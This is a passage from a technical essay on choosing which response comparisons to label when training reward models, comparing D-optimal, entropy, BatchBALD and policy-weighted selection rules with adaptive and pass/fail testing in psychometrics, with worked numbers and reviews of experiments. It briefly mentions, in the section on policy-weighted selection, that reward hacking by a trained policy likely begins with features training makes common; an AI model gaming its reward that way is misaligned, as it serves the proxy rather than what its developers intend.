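det(M + p(1 − p)·ddᵀ) = det(M)·[1 + p(1 − p)·dᵀM⁻¹d].

The best next comparison is therefore the one with the highest value of

p(1 − p) · dᵀM⁻¹d.

The first factor is the uncertainty of the label. The second is the current uncertainty about the difference in reward, the same quantity that Shenfeld and colleagues used to personalize chatbots. A comparison scores well only if both factors are reasonably large. Li and Zhao arrive at the same score for adaptive tests and for rankings.

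### When near ties are informative

Whether the 50% rule holds for comparisons as it does for test items depends on how the reward model represents responses.

If each response has its own strength, with nothing shared between responses, comparing them is like rating chess players. The second factor is then the variance of the difference between the two strengths. Among pairs with the same variance, near ties score highest, as in adaptive testing. Shen and colleagues point out that a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. But an uneven pair can score higher than an even one if its variance is large enough. An even pair with a variance of 0.2 scores 0.05, while a pair with a predicted split of 88 to 12 and a variance of 1 scores 0.105.

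Reward models don't work like this, because a separate strength for each response would be no help in scoring new ones. They use weights that all responses share, and this changes the answer. In the simplest case there is one feature with one weight. Suppose the feature is length, annotators like longer answers, and the open question is how much. If the lengths differ by d, the predicted reward difference is u = wd, and the information about w is

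d²p(1 − p) = (1/w²)·u²σ(u)(1 − σ(u)).

Since w is the same for every pair, the best pair has the highest value of u²σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). Setting the derivative to zero gives u·tanh(u/2) = 2, so u is about 2.4.

| Predicted reward difference, u | Predicted split | p(1 − p) | u²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50:50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62:38 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73:27 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88:12 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
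| 2.4 | 92:8 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 95:5 | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 4 | 98:2 | 0.018 | 0.283 |

When two answers are equally long, the annotator chooses at random, so the result carries no information about how much people value length. If each extra 100 words adds 0.8 to the reward, the most informative pairs differ by 300 words, and annotators should pick the longer answer about 92% of the time. A pair where they pick the longer answer 98% of the time is still more informative than one where they pick it 73% of the time.

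Test makers don't face this trade-off because an item's discrimination, a, and difficulty, b, are separate. They can choose an item with a high a and a b that gives the person an even chance of answering correctly. In a comparison with one feature, d determines both how strongly the answer depends on w and how predictable the answer is, so a larger difference that strengthens the dependence on w always makes the label more predictable too.

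With many features, a comparison can be close because the responses are nearly the same or because they differ a lot in ways that cancel out. With weights of 2 and 1, a pair with feature differences d = (1, −2) is an exact tie, and so is a pair with d = (0.05, −0.1), which might be two paraphrases of one answer. The differences in the second pair are a twentieth as large, so its label carries 1/400 of the information. A rule that uses only predicted probabilities would score both pairs the same, since each has a predicted probability of 50%.

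The testing rule therefore works when the pool contains many pairs whose features differ by about the same amount, since the least predictable of these pairs is usually the most informative. Such a pool is plausible with thousands of features, because two responses have many ways to differ without much effect on the reward. When the type of difference is fixed and only its size varies, the most informative size is the one that gives a 92:8 split, as in the one-feature case. If the features' effects on the reward cancel exactly, however, a larger difference is always more informative.

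If a batch contains only exact ties, its labels also cannot distinguish weights of (2, 1) from weights of (4, 2), because w·d = 0 for every tie and so Mw = 0. With two features, the feature differences of all exact ties lie on the same line, so the determinant of M stays at zero however many labels are collected.

### How other selection rules compare

Shen and colleagues compare D-optimal selection with several rules that use only part of this information. The differences show up even in a pool of four comparisons. The current weights are again 2 on warmth and 1 on brevity.

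| Comparison | Difference in (warmth, brevity) | Predicted reward difference | Predicted split | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −2) | 0 | 50:50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.05, −0.1) | 0 | 50:50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 95:5 | 0.045 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | 8 | 99.97:0.03 | 0.0003 |

If the budget allows two labels, four rules make four different choices:

| Rule | What it maximizes | Choice | Determinant of M |
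|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy sampling | Uncertainty of the predicted labels | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Largest predicted difference | Sum of the gaps in predicted reward | 3 and 4 | 0.00002 |
| Feature-only design | Determinant of Σ ddᵀ | 1 and 4 | 0.005 |
| D-optimal selection | Determinant of Σ p(1 − p)·ddᵀ | 1 and 3 | 0.10 |

D-optimal selection necessarily scores highest on its own criterion, so the last column only shows how far the others fall short. Entropy sampling, the most direct translation of the 50% rule, selects the paraphrases. Choosing the largest predicted difference yields a label that is almost certain in advance. The argument for this rule is that developers ultimately want responses with high rewards, so they should check the ones that the model rates highest. Feature-only design spreads its choices well but ignores how predictable each label is. It would be the right rule if annotators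 gave numerical ratings with constant noise instead of choosing a winner.

BatchBALD, a method from Bayesian machine learning, measures information by how much plausible versions of the reward model disagree about a comparison, so it needs no matrix. It requires many such versions, sampled from the distribution that the labels so far support. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) writes the score for a single comparison as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every version gives response A a 50% chance of being preferred, both terms equal 1 bit and the score is zero, because the label would be noise under every version. If half the versions give A a 90% chance and the other half 10%, the averaged prediction is still 50%, but each version's prediction has an entropy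 of only 0.47 bits. The score is then 0.53 bits, and the label would show which half is more likely to be right. BatchBALD scores all the comparisons in a batch together, so it doesn't count the same information twice.

Sampling many versions of a large neural network takes a lot of computation. Researchers often train several separate networks instead, or switch off random parts of one network, but Zhou and Biyik note that the quality of the second method is disputed. Their method tracks uncertainty in only a small subspace of the network's parameters. In simulated control tasks, it ran much faster than the four other Bayesian methods they tried and needed no more labels. They did not test it on language models.

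If the distribution over the weights is normal, its entropy depends only on the determinant of the covariance matrix, and BatchBALD has the same objective as D-optimal selection. Shen and colleagues use this connection to motivate a past-aware version, which adds the information from earlier batches to M before scoring new comparisons. Some such addition is essential for a large model, because the matrix for a batch of 1,000 comparisons has rank at most 1,000, so with 4,096 features its determinant is zero for every batch. Adding past information, or a small constant to the diagonal to represent prior knowledge, fixes this.

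There are too many ways of choosing 500 comparisons out of 20,000 to check them all. Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start by assuming that the whole pool will be labeled, calculate how sensitive the determinant is to each comparison, and keep the comparisons with the largest effect. This amounts to ranking by p(1 − p)·dᵀM⁻¹d, with M calculated from the whole pool. The method is fast enough to choose pairs while a user waits, but it scores every comparison separately, so two near-copies with high scores can both end up in the batch. Greedy selection avoids this by updating M after each choice. If a comparison scores s, an exact copy scores s/(1 + s) once the first is in the batch, so a score of 1 falls to 0.5.

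### The experiments by Shen, Sun and Ton

A neural network reward model isn't linear in its inputs, but its output is a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer, so Shen and colleagues apply the linear theory to those features. After each batch of labels, they retrain the whole network, which changes the features, and then recalculate the scores.

The experiments used responses from three open language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. The reward model was a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units, and its input was an embedding (a numerical summary) of the prompt and response. Existing open reward models, not human annotators, supplied the labels and served as the ground truth in testing.

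In each round, the researchers drew 500 of about 40,000 training prompts. Each prompt had ten responses, which gave 22,500 possible comparisons in total, and the researchers randomly selected 20,000 of these as the candidate pool. They then used eight methods to choose between 125 and 1,000 comparisons for labeling. The methods were random selection, entropy sampling, largest predicted difference, feature-only design, BatchBALD, the two versions of D-optimal selection, and a coreset method, which looks for a small subset that would train nearly the same model as the full pool. The researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

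The evaluation used 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each. It measured how closely each reward model's ranking of the responses matched the true ranking, and the true reward of the response the model ranked first. The two D-optimal methods did best on both measures across the language models and datasets, and their results varied much less from run to run than those of the other methods. Doubling the number of prompts per round or the size of the hidden layers made little difference. The results are presented as learning curves, with no estimate of how many labels a developer would save.

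Smaller batches improved both D-optimal methods and made training steadier, while the other methods showed no clear trend. A likely reason is that D-optimal scores depend on the last-layer features as well as the predictions, and both are out of date by the end of a large batch. Buying 10,000 labels in batches of 125 allows 80 rounds of selection, compared with ten for batches of 1,000. Retraining such a small network on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes, so Shen and colleagues recommend small batches and frequent retraining. A campaign with six weekly deliveries can't do this unless it changes its contract.

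#### Comparisons across prompts

The researchers also let the methods pair responses to different prompts. The 5,000 responses in a round form about 25 million such pairs, counting both orders, from which they again drew 20,000 at random. In most cases every method learned faster from these pairs than from pairs within a prompt. Entropy sampling improved the most, but the D-optimal methods remained the best.

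Two responses by the same model to the same prompt often resemble each other, so many of the pairs with the closest scores within a prompt are probably near-copies. The near ties worth labeling are between responses to different prompts, because these responses usually differ in many features whose effects on the score cancel out.

It is much less clear that people can make these comparisons. A reward model gives every response a number, so any two responses can be ranked, even a good recipe and a mediocre cover letter. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes people also judge responses to all prompts on one scale. They consider this reasonable when two prompts differ by a single word and mean the same thing. The assumption may fail for less similar prompts, and the simulated annotators could not have revealed this.

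#### Limits and an independent test

Using simulated annotators also favors the method in other ways. They all share one reward function, so they don't differ in taste, and they never get tired or misread a long answer. Shen and colleagues stress that selection can only be as good as the embeddings, and they wonder whether embeddings learned for writing text are right for representing human values. Liu and colleagues add that researchers haven't fully studied how accurate these linear approximations are for deep reward models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by freezing the language model and training only the final weights. This keeps the features fixed, so the theory applies, but the model can't learn better features from the new labels.

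Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, tested some of the same rules on real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the public site now called Arena. The rules chose 256 to 1,024 comparisons for an LLM judge to label, and each run also had a separate set of 32 to 512 human labels. The researchers repeated this with 17 judges and 15 random splits of the data. They then calculated the resulting policy's regret, which is how much worse it was than the policy from a reference reward model fitted to other human labels.

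| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Entropy sampling | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Past-aware D-optimal | 2.46 | 58.2% |
| Du and colleagues' method | 1.99 | 58.3% |

D-optimal selection had half the regret of random selection, and entropy sampling left the reward model worse than it had been before the new labels. Entropy sampling should do badly in this test because the reward models had only two features, so the near ties it picks almost all measure the same trade-off. The judges' biases may have made its result worse. Du and colleagues got the lowest regret by estimating those biases together with the reward and by giving more weight to errors that would change the policy.

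Accuracy in predicting human choices barely changed. D-optimal and random selection both reached 58.2%, and the best method beat the model with no new labels by only half a percentage point. Two features may be too few to predict people's choices well, however carefully the comparisons are chosen.

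## Choosing comparisons for the decision that the reward model will serve

D-optimal selection is designed to estimate all of a reward model's weights precisely, but few developers need that. They use the model to pick the better of two responses or to train a policy, and many errors in the weights affect neither use. In Du and colleagues' study, for instance, labeling D-optimal comparisons led to a better policy than labeling random ones, but it did not improve predictions of people's choices. Designers of licensing exams have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem, because a licensing board only needs to know who passes.

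### Tests that only decide who passes

*The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* (Eggen, 2008) distinguishes estimating a person's ability precisely from placing the person in one of a few classes. The number of questions needed to classify someone depends on how far their ability is from the cut score, the ability that separates a pass from a fail. Suppose every item has a = 1 and matches the candidate's ability perfectly, so that it gives 0.25 units of information. For someone whose ability is 2 above the cut score, a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate) typically clears the cut after four items. For someone only 0.2 above it, that takes about 384 items. Measuring both people with a standard error of 0.3 would take about 44 items each, which is eleven times as many as the first person needs and far too few for the second.

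The simplest pass/fail test checks after every answer whether the whole interval lies on one side of the cut. *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007) gives an example with a cut score of 0.75 in which this takes 16 items.

The main alternative is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in factories. The test maker sets an indifference zone around the cut score, where either decision is acceptable. After each answer, the computer divides the probability of all the answers so far for a candidate at the top of the zone by their probability for one at the bottom. If the test maker accepts a 5% error rate in each direction, the candidate passes when this ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and fails when it drops to 1/19. In one of Thompson's examples, a candidate at the top of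 the zone has a 72% chance of answering an item correctly, compared with 52% for one at the bottom. A correct answer multiplies the ratio by 0.72/0.52, or 1.38, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.28/0.48, or 0.58. If all items were like this, the test would pass a candidate whose first ten answers were correct and fail one whose first six were wrong.

In Eggen's simulations with a bank of 250 mathematics items, the interval method classified 94.6% of people correctly using an average of 15.4 items. The SPRT, with its widest indifference zone and a 5% error rate, classified 95.2% correctly using an average of 11.4. Spray and Reckase (1996), in *Comparison of SPRT and Sequential Bayes Procedures for Classifying Examinees*, had also found that the SPRT needed fewer items than a Bayesian method at the same accuracy. But Thompson points out that they chose the items for both methods in a way that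 suits the SPRT, so he considers the question open.

The position of the cut score matters more than these details. Lin and Spray (2000), in *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing*, simulated 100,000 people taking a test drawn from 360 college admission items. The SPRT needed about 65 items per person with a cut score near the average ability (−0.32), 17 with a cut of 0.81, and 6 with a cut of 1.79, because almost everyone was clearly below that highest cut. Accuracy rose from 94.5% to 99.1%, but failing everyone at the highest cut would already have been right 96% of the time.

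#### Which items to ask

Spray and Reckase advised test makers to choose the items with the most information at the cut score, not at the current estimate of the candidate's ability. Everyone gets the same items in the same order (unless the test maker adds some randomness), and only the length of the test differs. Thompson would not call such a test adaptive. Lin and Spray compared three ways of measuring an item's usefulness around the cut score and found almost no difference between them.

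Nydick (2014), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test and Binary Item Response Models*, calls the advice "a bit too simplistic", because the best item also depends on the candidate's ability. A small calculation supports this. Suppose the candidate's ability is 2, the cut score is 0, the indifference zone runs from −0.3 to 0.3, and the items have a = 1 and no guessing. An item at either the cut score or the candidate's ability raises the logarithm of the ratio by 0.23 on average, while an item halfway between them, with a difficulty of 1, raises it by 0.28. Passing requires a total of 2.94, the logarithm of 19, so the candidate would need to answer about 11 halfway items or about 13 of either other kind. Nydick's rule chooses the item with the best expected effect on the ratio, given the current ability estimate, and it produced noticeably shorter tests without losing accuracy.

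The NCLEX makes a pass/fail decision using items matched to the candidate's ability. This makes sense for a test that stops once the confidence interval around the ability estimate excludes the passing standard, because these items shrink the interval fastest. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, candidates very close to the passing standard continue to the maximum length. The computer then drops the 95% confidence requirement and passes anyone whose final ability estimate is at or above the standard.

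When a test measures several abilities, the decision usually depends on a combination of them. *Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing for Classifying Examinees With Within-Dimensionality* (van Groen, Eggen and Veldkamp, 2016) applies the SPRT to such a combination but still chooses items by the determinant of the information matrix, calculated at the cut score or at a projected ability estimate. The determinant also increases with information about combinations of abilities that don't affect the decision, and a reward model with thousands of weights has a great many irrelevant combinations of weights.

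### Predicting which response wins

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, by Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun, applies the pass/fail idea to reward models, with the goal of predicting the winner of every comparison in the candidate pool. Each comparison is like a test taker facing a cut score of zero, since only the sign of the reward difference w·d matters. A comparison needs more labels until its interval for w·d excludes zero, regardless of the interval's width.

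For each comparison, their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of its interval, then selects the comparison with the largest result for labeling. A positive result is how much the half-width must still shrink for the interval to exclude zero.

| Comparison | Estimated reward difference | Half-width of interval | Half-width minus size of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
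| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The greedy rule selects comparison 2. Selecting the comparison with the widest interval would give comparison 1, whose winner is already clear, and selecting the one closest to a tie would give comparison 3, which already has many labels or closely resembles comparisons that do.

Comparisons differ from examinees in one important way. They share the same weights, so a label on one comparison can settle another. Zhao and Jun therefore also derive a rule for the whole pool. It divides the labels among the comparisons so as to minimize

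the largest value, over all comparisons, of √(dᵀM⁻¹d) / |w·d|,

where M is the information matrix for that division. The numerator is proportional to the width of the interval, and the denominator is its distance from zero. G-optimal design, a standard alternative to D-optimal selection, minimizes the largest numerator and ignores the denominator.

The weights are unknown, so the full algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal batch to get a first estimate. In each later round, it recalculates the best division of labels, drops every comparison whose estimated difference exceeds a threshold, and halves the threshold for the next round. When no comparisons are left, it collects a new label for every query it made in these rounds, because the proof requires a final dataset that earlier answers did not influence. This roughly doubles the labeling cost. It also assumes that a second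 label for the same comparison is independent of the first, which would require a different annotator or one who does not remember the first answer.

In return, the number of labels adapts to the difficulty of the pool. It grows with the square of the ratio above, so halving the closest reward difference can quadruple the labels needed, just as in a pass/fail test. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed by any method that is reliably correct on all such problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term in their method's label count is at most 1.2 times this bound if no reward difference in the pool is larger than 2, and at most 7 times if none is larger than 4.

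They also construct a case in which the greedy rule needs far fewer labels. Each comparison measures one of d weights, which all equal 1 except the last, which equals a small number ε. Looking for the widest interval spreads labels almost evenly and takes about d/ε² of them. The greedy rule stops labeling the easy comparisons early and takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Real comparisons overlap far more than these, so the reduction should be smaller.

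#### Zhao and Jun's experiments

Zhao and Jun compared selection rules on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons, using a small frozen language model, Gemma 2 2B, with batches of 50 labels and averaging the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection, D-optimal selection and three other rules. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved slowly, while choosing the comparisons closest to a tie started badly and caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the slowdown to their D-optimal baseline ignoring the labels, but their formula for it includes the current estimate of the weights, which depends on the labels.

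They then used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule outperformed all five alternatives at all three labeling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The full algorithm was tested only on artificial data, with 100 comparisons and 15 weights. Sixty comparisons were easy, and 40 had true reward differences of only 0.045 to 0.09. The algorithm settled more comparisons than any alternative at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Choosing the comparisons closest to a tie did much worse than every other method, because the 40 hard comparisons all measured nearly the same thing and the other weights got few labels.

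Twenty thousand labels is a lot for 100 comparisons, and most of the difficulty came from pairs that people would split about 51 to 49 or 52 to 48. If the goal is to get every winner right, a mistake on such a pair counts as much as a mistake on a 95 to 5 pair. No number of labels can settle an exact tie, so the theory has to assume that there are none. Test makers address this problem with the indifference zone. Thompson also describes tests that weigh errors by how serious they are, since licensing a doctor slightly below the standard matters much less than licensing one far below it.

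### Training a good policy

Even a reward model that predicts every winner correctly can produce a bad policy. Weights of (2, 1) and (4, 2) predict the same winners, but the second set doubles every reward difference. With the same penalty τ, the policy trained on it moves twice as far from the reference model in log probability. Zhao and Jun leave open how reward model accuracy relates to the final policy.

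Han and colleagues judge a set of comparisons by the policy trained on it, which they assume the developer trains with DPO. Their measure is the optimality gap, or how far the trained policy falls short of the best one in average reward minus the divergence penalty. They use two approximations to derive their selection criterion.

- Near the best policy the objective is flat, so an error Δ in the policy's parameters costs roughly (β/2)·ΔᵀIΔ. The matrix I measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy's probabilities. If the parameters are weights on fixed features, I is the covariance of those features among the policy's responses to the same prompt.
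- The errors that remain after n labels are largest in the directions that the chosen comparisons measure poorly. If Σ is the average of ggᵀ over the chosen comparisons, where g is β times the feature difference d, then the covariance of the errors is proportional to Σ⁻¹/n.

Combining the two gives an expected gap proportional to

tr(I·Σ⁻¹)/n,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I is technically a Fisher information matrix, but for the policy's responses and not for the annotators' labels. It acts as a set of importance weights. Suppose the policy's answers hardly ever differ in their use of rhyme. The weight on rhyme then barely affects what the policy writes, and labels that measure it are mostly wasted.

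Han and colleagues prove that with enough labels the gap after DPO is at most a constant times this quantity, and that no other method of estimating the policy from the same comparisons can bring the gap, averaged over the plausible parameters, below a smaller constant times the same quantity. Choosing comparisons that halve the trace is therefore roughly equivalent to doubling the number of labels. They assume, among other things, that the policy family contains the best policy and that the pool has at least two clearly different responses to every prompt. If the pool contains only near-copies, no number of labels can make up for the responses it lacks.

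Calculating I and Σ exactly would require knowing the best policy, so the practical version uses the reference model instead. This nearly reaches the best possible trace if the best policy is close to the reference. It also lets a team choose the whole first batch before buying any labels. Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so it ignores how predictable each label is. Little is lost at that stage because the reward that DPO infers from the reference model is zero for every response, which makes every predicted preference 50:50.

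#### Han and colleagues' experiments

In Han and colleagues' simulations, comparing the responses that the policy was most likely to generate worked badly and hardly improved with a larger budget. Their method came close to an ideal version that was given the true rewards. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, it reduced the gap by 4–44% compared with Dope, a method based on D-optimal design, and by 58–61% compared with a one-batch version of another method, ActiveDPO.

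The first language-model experiment used GPT-2-large, a small, old model, to write IMDb film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and the budget was 175 comparisons. In the first version, the researchers chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In the second, they kept 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs among eight responses to each. Their method gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than taking the first 175 prompts in the first version or the first two responses in the second. They drew new prompts and responses for each of the 30 runs of the first version and 80 runs of the second, so these baselines should amount to random selection.

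The second experiment is weaker evidence. The researchers selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and used them to train Pythia-2.8B with DPO. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers to 500 test prompts with the answers that annotators had preferred in the original data. The selected comparisons gave a higher win rate than the baseline at both budgets and at all three sampling temperatures. But the baseline was the first 80,400 or 96,480 comparisons in the training data. Unless the data was in random order, a random selection of the same size might have beaten the baseline too. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about two percentage points.

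Neither language-model experiment included D-optimal selection, so the evidence that policy weighting improves on it comes from the simulations. Du and colleagues' policy-weighted method beat D-optimal selection on real comparisons, but their correction for biased LLM judges may be the reason it did better.

### One pool, three different choices

Suppose a reward model has three features, and the pool contains three comparisons, each between responses that differ by one unit in a single feature. Earlier labels have produced estimates of the weights, with independent errors. The last column of the table shows how much each feature varies among the policy's answers to a prompt. Humor is a yes-or-no feature, and about one answer in twenty contains a joke.

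| Responses differ in | Estimated weight | Standard error | 95% interval | Variance in the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 4.2 | 0.05 |
| Brevity | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.7 to 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Warmth | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 1.00 |

With money for one more label, each aim leads to a different choice:

| Aim | Score | Humor | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise weights | p(1 − p) × squared standard error | **0.090** | 0.040 | 0.044 |
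| Correct winners | Half-width minus size of estimate | −0.24 | **0.68** | −0.22 |
| Good policy | Expected fall in the weight's variance × variance in the policy's answers | 0.004 | 0.001 | **0.011** |

The weight on humor is the least certain, so D-optimal selection asks about that, even though the funnier answer has a predicted 90% chance of winning. Only the brevity comparison has an unclear winner. For the policy, brevity is the worst choice of the three, because its weight is already fairly precise and the policy's answers don't vary much in length. Warmth varies a lot, so even a small improvement in its weight affects many answers. (The policy score includes p(1 − p), since there are now labels from which to predict it.)

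The third choice depends on the policy staying as it is. A weight of 2.2 on humor strongly rewards the policy for making more jokes. If training raised the share of answers with jokes from one in twenty to one in four, the variance would rise to 0.19 and the humor comparison would score 0.015, more than the warmth comparison. A selection rule based on the reference model can therefore undervalue comparisons on features that training is about to make common, and reward hacking is likely to start with those features.

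### A procedure for choosing the aim

1. Write down which step will use the reward model's scores, and which errors would do damage there. This should happen before anyone builds the candidate pool, since the aim also determines which responses are worth generating.
2. If the scores (or the comparisons themselves, with DPO) will train a policy, weight the selection by I. Estimate I from the current policy's answers and recalculate it whenever the policy changes. Spend part of each batch on D-optimal comparisons, to cover features that are still rare in the policy's answers.
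3. If the reward model will only choose between responses to the same prompt, aim for correct winners, but add an indifference zone. A team that doesn't care about pairs closer than 55:45 can use a zone from −0.2 to 0.2. A comparison is then settled once its interval lies entirely above −0.2 or entirely below 0.2, so even an exact tie eventually stops using up labels.
4. If an answer must reach a minimum score before users see it, there is a real cut score, but none of these rules is enough. Comparisons within prompts leave each prompt's reward level undetermined, so the team first needs comparisons or ratings that link the prompts.
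5. If several teams will use the data, or nobody yet knows how, aim for precise weights. D-optimal selection is rarely the best choice for one particular decision, but it doesn't leave any feature unmeasured.
6. Before paying for labels, score the same pool under each aim that seems reasonable and compare the resulting batches. This costs only computation. If the batches mostly overlap, use the simplest rule. If they don't, look at the comparisons that only one rule selects and ask whether a wrong answer there would change anything that the team plans to do.

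## Selecting comparisons while the estimates are still poor

Selection rules use estimates as if they were known values. An adaptive test scores each item by its estimated discrimination, and an annotation campaign scores each comparison by features and predicted probabilities that come from the labels so far. Early on, these estimates can be badly wrong, and the errors don't cancel out, because a rule that picks the highest scores tends to pick those that errors have inflated.

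### Capitalization on chance

Psychometricians call this problem capitalization on chance. Suppose a bank has 100 items, all with a true discrimination of 1, and calibration estimates each discrimination with a standard error of 0.2. The ten items with the highest estimates will average about 1.35, but selecting them gains nothing because all the items are equally good. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so these ten seem to provide about 1.8 times as much information as they really do. At their peaks, they appear to supply 4.6 units in total, which implies a standard error of 0.47. They actually supply 2.5 units, for a standard error of 0.63, so the reported standard error is about a quarter too small.

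The estimated information would be only 4% too high for ten items chosen at random, but 2.1 times the true value for the ten that look most informative out of 400. The overestimate grows with the size of the bank because a larger bank contains more extreme errors, and candidate pools for reward models often have far more than 400 items.

Real items do differ in discrimination, so items with high estimates still tend to be better. If the true discriminations vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the ten items with the highest estimates will have an average estimate of 1.62 and an average true value of 1.43. That is well above 1, but the test maker still overstates their information by about 27%. A prior can correct this. True differences account for 69% of the variance in the estimates (0.09 out of 0.13), so the test maker should move every estimate 31% of the way back toward 1,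 which turns the average of 1.62 into 1.43.

### Evidence from simulated tests

Van der Linden and Glas published influential simulations of the problem in 2000, which Olea, Barrada and colleagues summarize in *Computerized Adaptive Testing: The Capitalization on Chance Problem* (2012). According to that summary, the computer chose items more often if they had been calibrated on smaller samples, especially samples of 250 people, so the least reliable estimates had the most influence. This happened with several selection rules and even in tests of 40 items. Limiting how often an item could appear only partly solved the problem.

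Olea and colleagues then ran larger simulations based on a test of English grammar. They built banks of 197 and 788 items, calibrated them on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people, and gave adaptive and random tests of 20 to 40 items. With calibration on 500 people, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.99 for difficulty but only about 0.73 for discrimination. With the larger bank and a sample of 500, more than 90% of the items given to some people of medium ability had overestimated discriminations.

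For abilities between −1 and 2, adaptive tests overstated their information by about 30% with a calibration sample of 500, and by nearly 40% in the worst cases. With a sample of 1,000, they overstated it by 12–24%. Random tests overstated it only slightly. An overstatement of 40% makes the standard error about 15% too small, which can end a variable-length test too early.

Capitalization on chance mostly made the tests look more accurate than they were. It hardly reduced the accuracy of the ability estimates themselves. In the middle of the range, the estimates were about as accurate with a calibration sample of 500 as with 1,000, and adaptive tests remained more accurate than random ones.

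Being cautious about items with uncertain estimates has done little to improve accuracy. Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared a standard adaptive test with five more cautious versions. With 20 items, the standard test had an average error of 0.80, and the cautious versions ranged from 0.82 to 0.88. They suggest that caution might matter more in a bank with larger calibration errors. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)*, a study of a bank of health questions, reports a correlation of 0.82 between items' estimated discriminations and their standard errors, but penalizing the uncertain items would hardly have changed the items' ranking.

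Very small calibration samples do harm the estimates, however. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated a bank of 300 items with as few as 100 answers per item. Ignoring calibration error biased the ability estimates by up to 40% of a standard deviation, mainly for people with very high or very low ability. The researchers then tried a fully Bayesian test, which keeps 10,000 plausible versions of each item's parameters and averages over them when it selects items and updates the ability estimate. The Bayesian test reduced the bias by up to 84%, and it was about as accurate with 100 answers per item as with 300 or 500. It also used a different calibration method, with a prior that pulls extreme items toward the average, which may account for some of the improvement.

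Test makers can also use separate data to check for capitalization on chance. Van der Linden and Glas (2001) proposed a form of cross-validation in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*. In a 2002 dissertation described by Olea and colleagues, Willse calibrated each bank twice, using one set of estimates to select items and the other to calculate ability and information. In the example with 100 equal items, the ten selected items would average 1.35 in the first set but about 1 in the second, because the second set's errors did not affect which items were selected.

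### Two ways to delay the search for information

Test makers can also avoid relying on information early in a test. Stratification by discrimination, which Chang and Ying proposed, saves the sharpest items until the computer has a reasonable estimate of ability, because these items lose the most information when the aim is off. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, gives the example of choosing nine items from a bank of 90:

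1. Group items of similar difficulty, for instance in 30 blocks of three.
2. Put the least discriminating item from each block into the first stratum, the next into the second and the most discriminating into the third. Each stratum then has 30 items that cover the full range of difficulty.
3. Take the first three questions from the first stratum, choosing the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate each time.
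4. Take the next three from the second stratum and the last three from the third in the same way.

Without the blocks in step 1, the third stratum could run short of easy items, because highly discriminating items also tend to be difficult.

Stratification reduces capitalization on chance because it never ranks items by discrimination within a stratum. In the example with 100 equal items, the top stratum would contain mostly overestimates and the bottom one mostly underestimates, so a test that drew equally from all strata would overstate its information by only about 4%, the same as a random test. However, the method needs a large bank and a fixed test length. It may also use too few of the best items at the end, so *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Gu, Ling and Qu, 2019) takes more items from the higher strata.

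The progressive method starts with random selection and gradually gives more weight to information. Fink, König and Frey (2024), in *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, include it in their design for the international school assessment PISA. Before each question, the computer takes four steps:

1. Calculate the information I of every unused item at the current ability estimate, and call the highest value H.
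2. Draw a random number R between 0 and H for each item.
3. Calculate the weight w = (1 − s)R + sI, where s is the share of the test that the person has already answered.
4. Choose the item with the highest weight, subject to the test's other rules.

Suppose a test has 20 questions and two items are still candidates. For simplicity, the random numbers are the same at both points in the test.

| | Item A | Item B |
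|---|---|---|
| Information, I | 0.80 | 0.40 |
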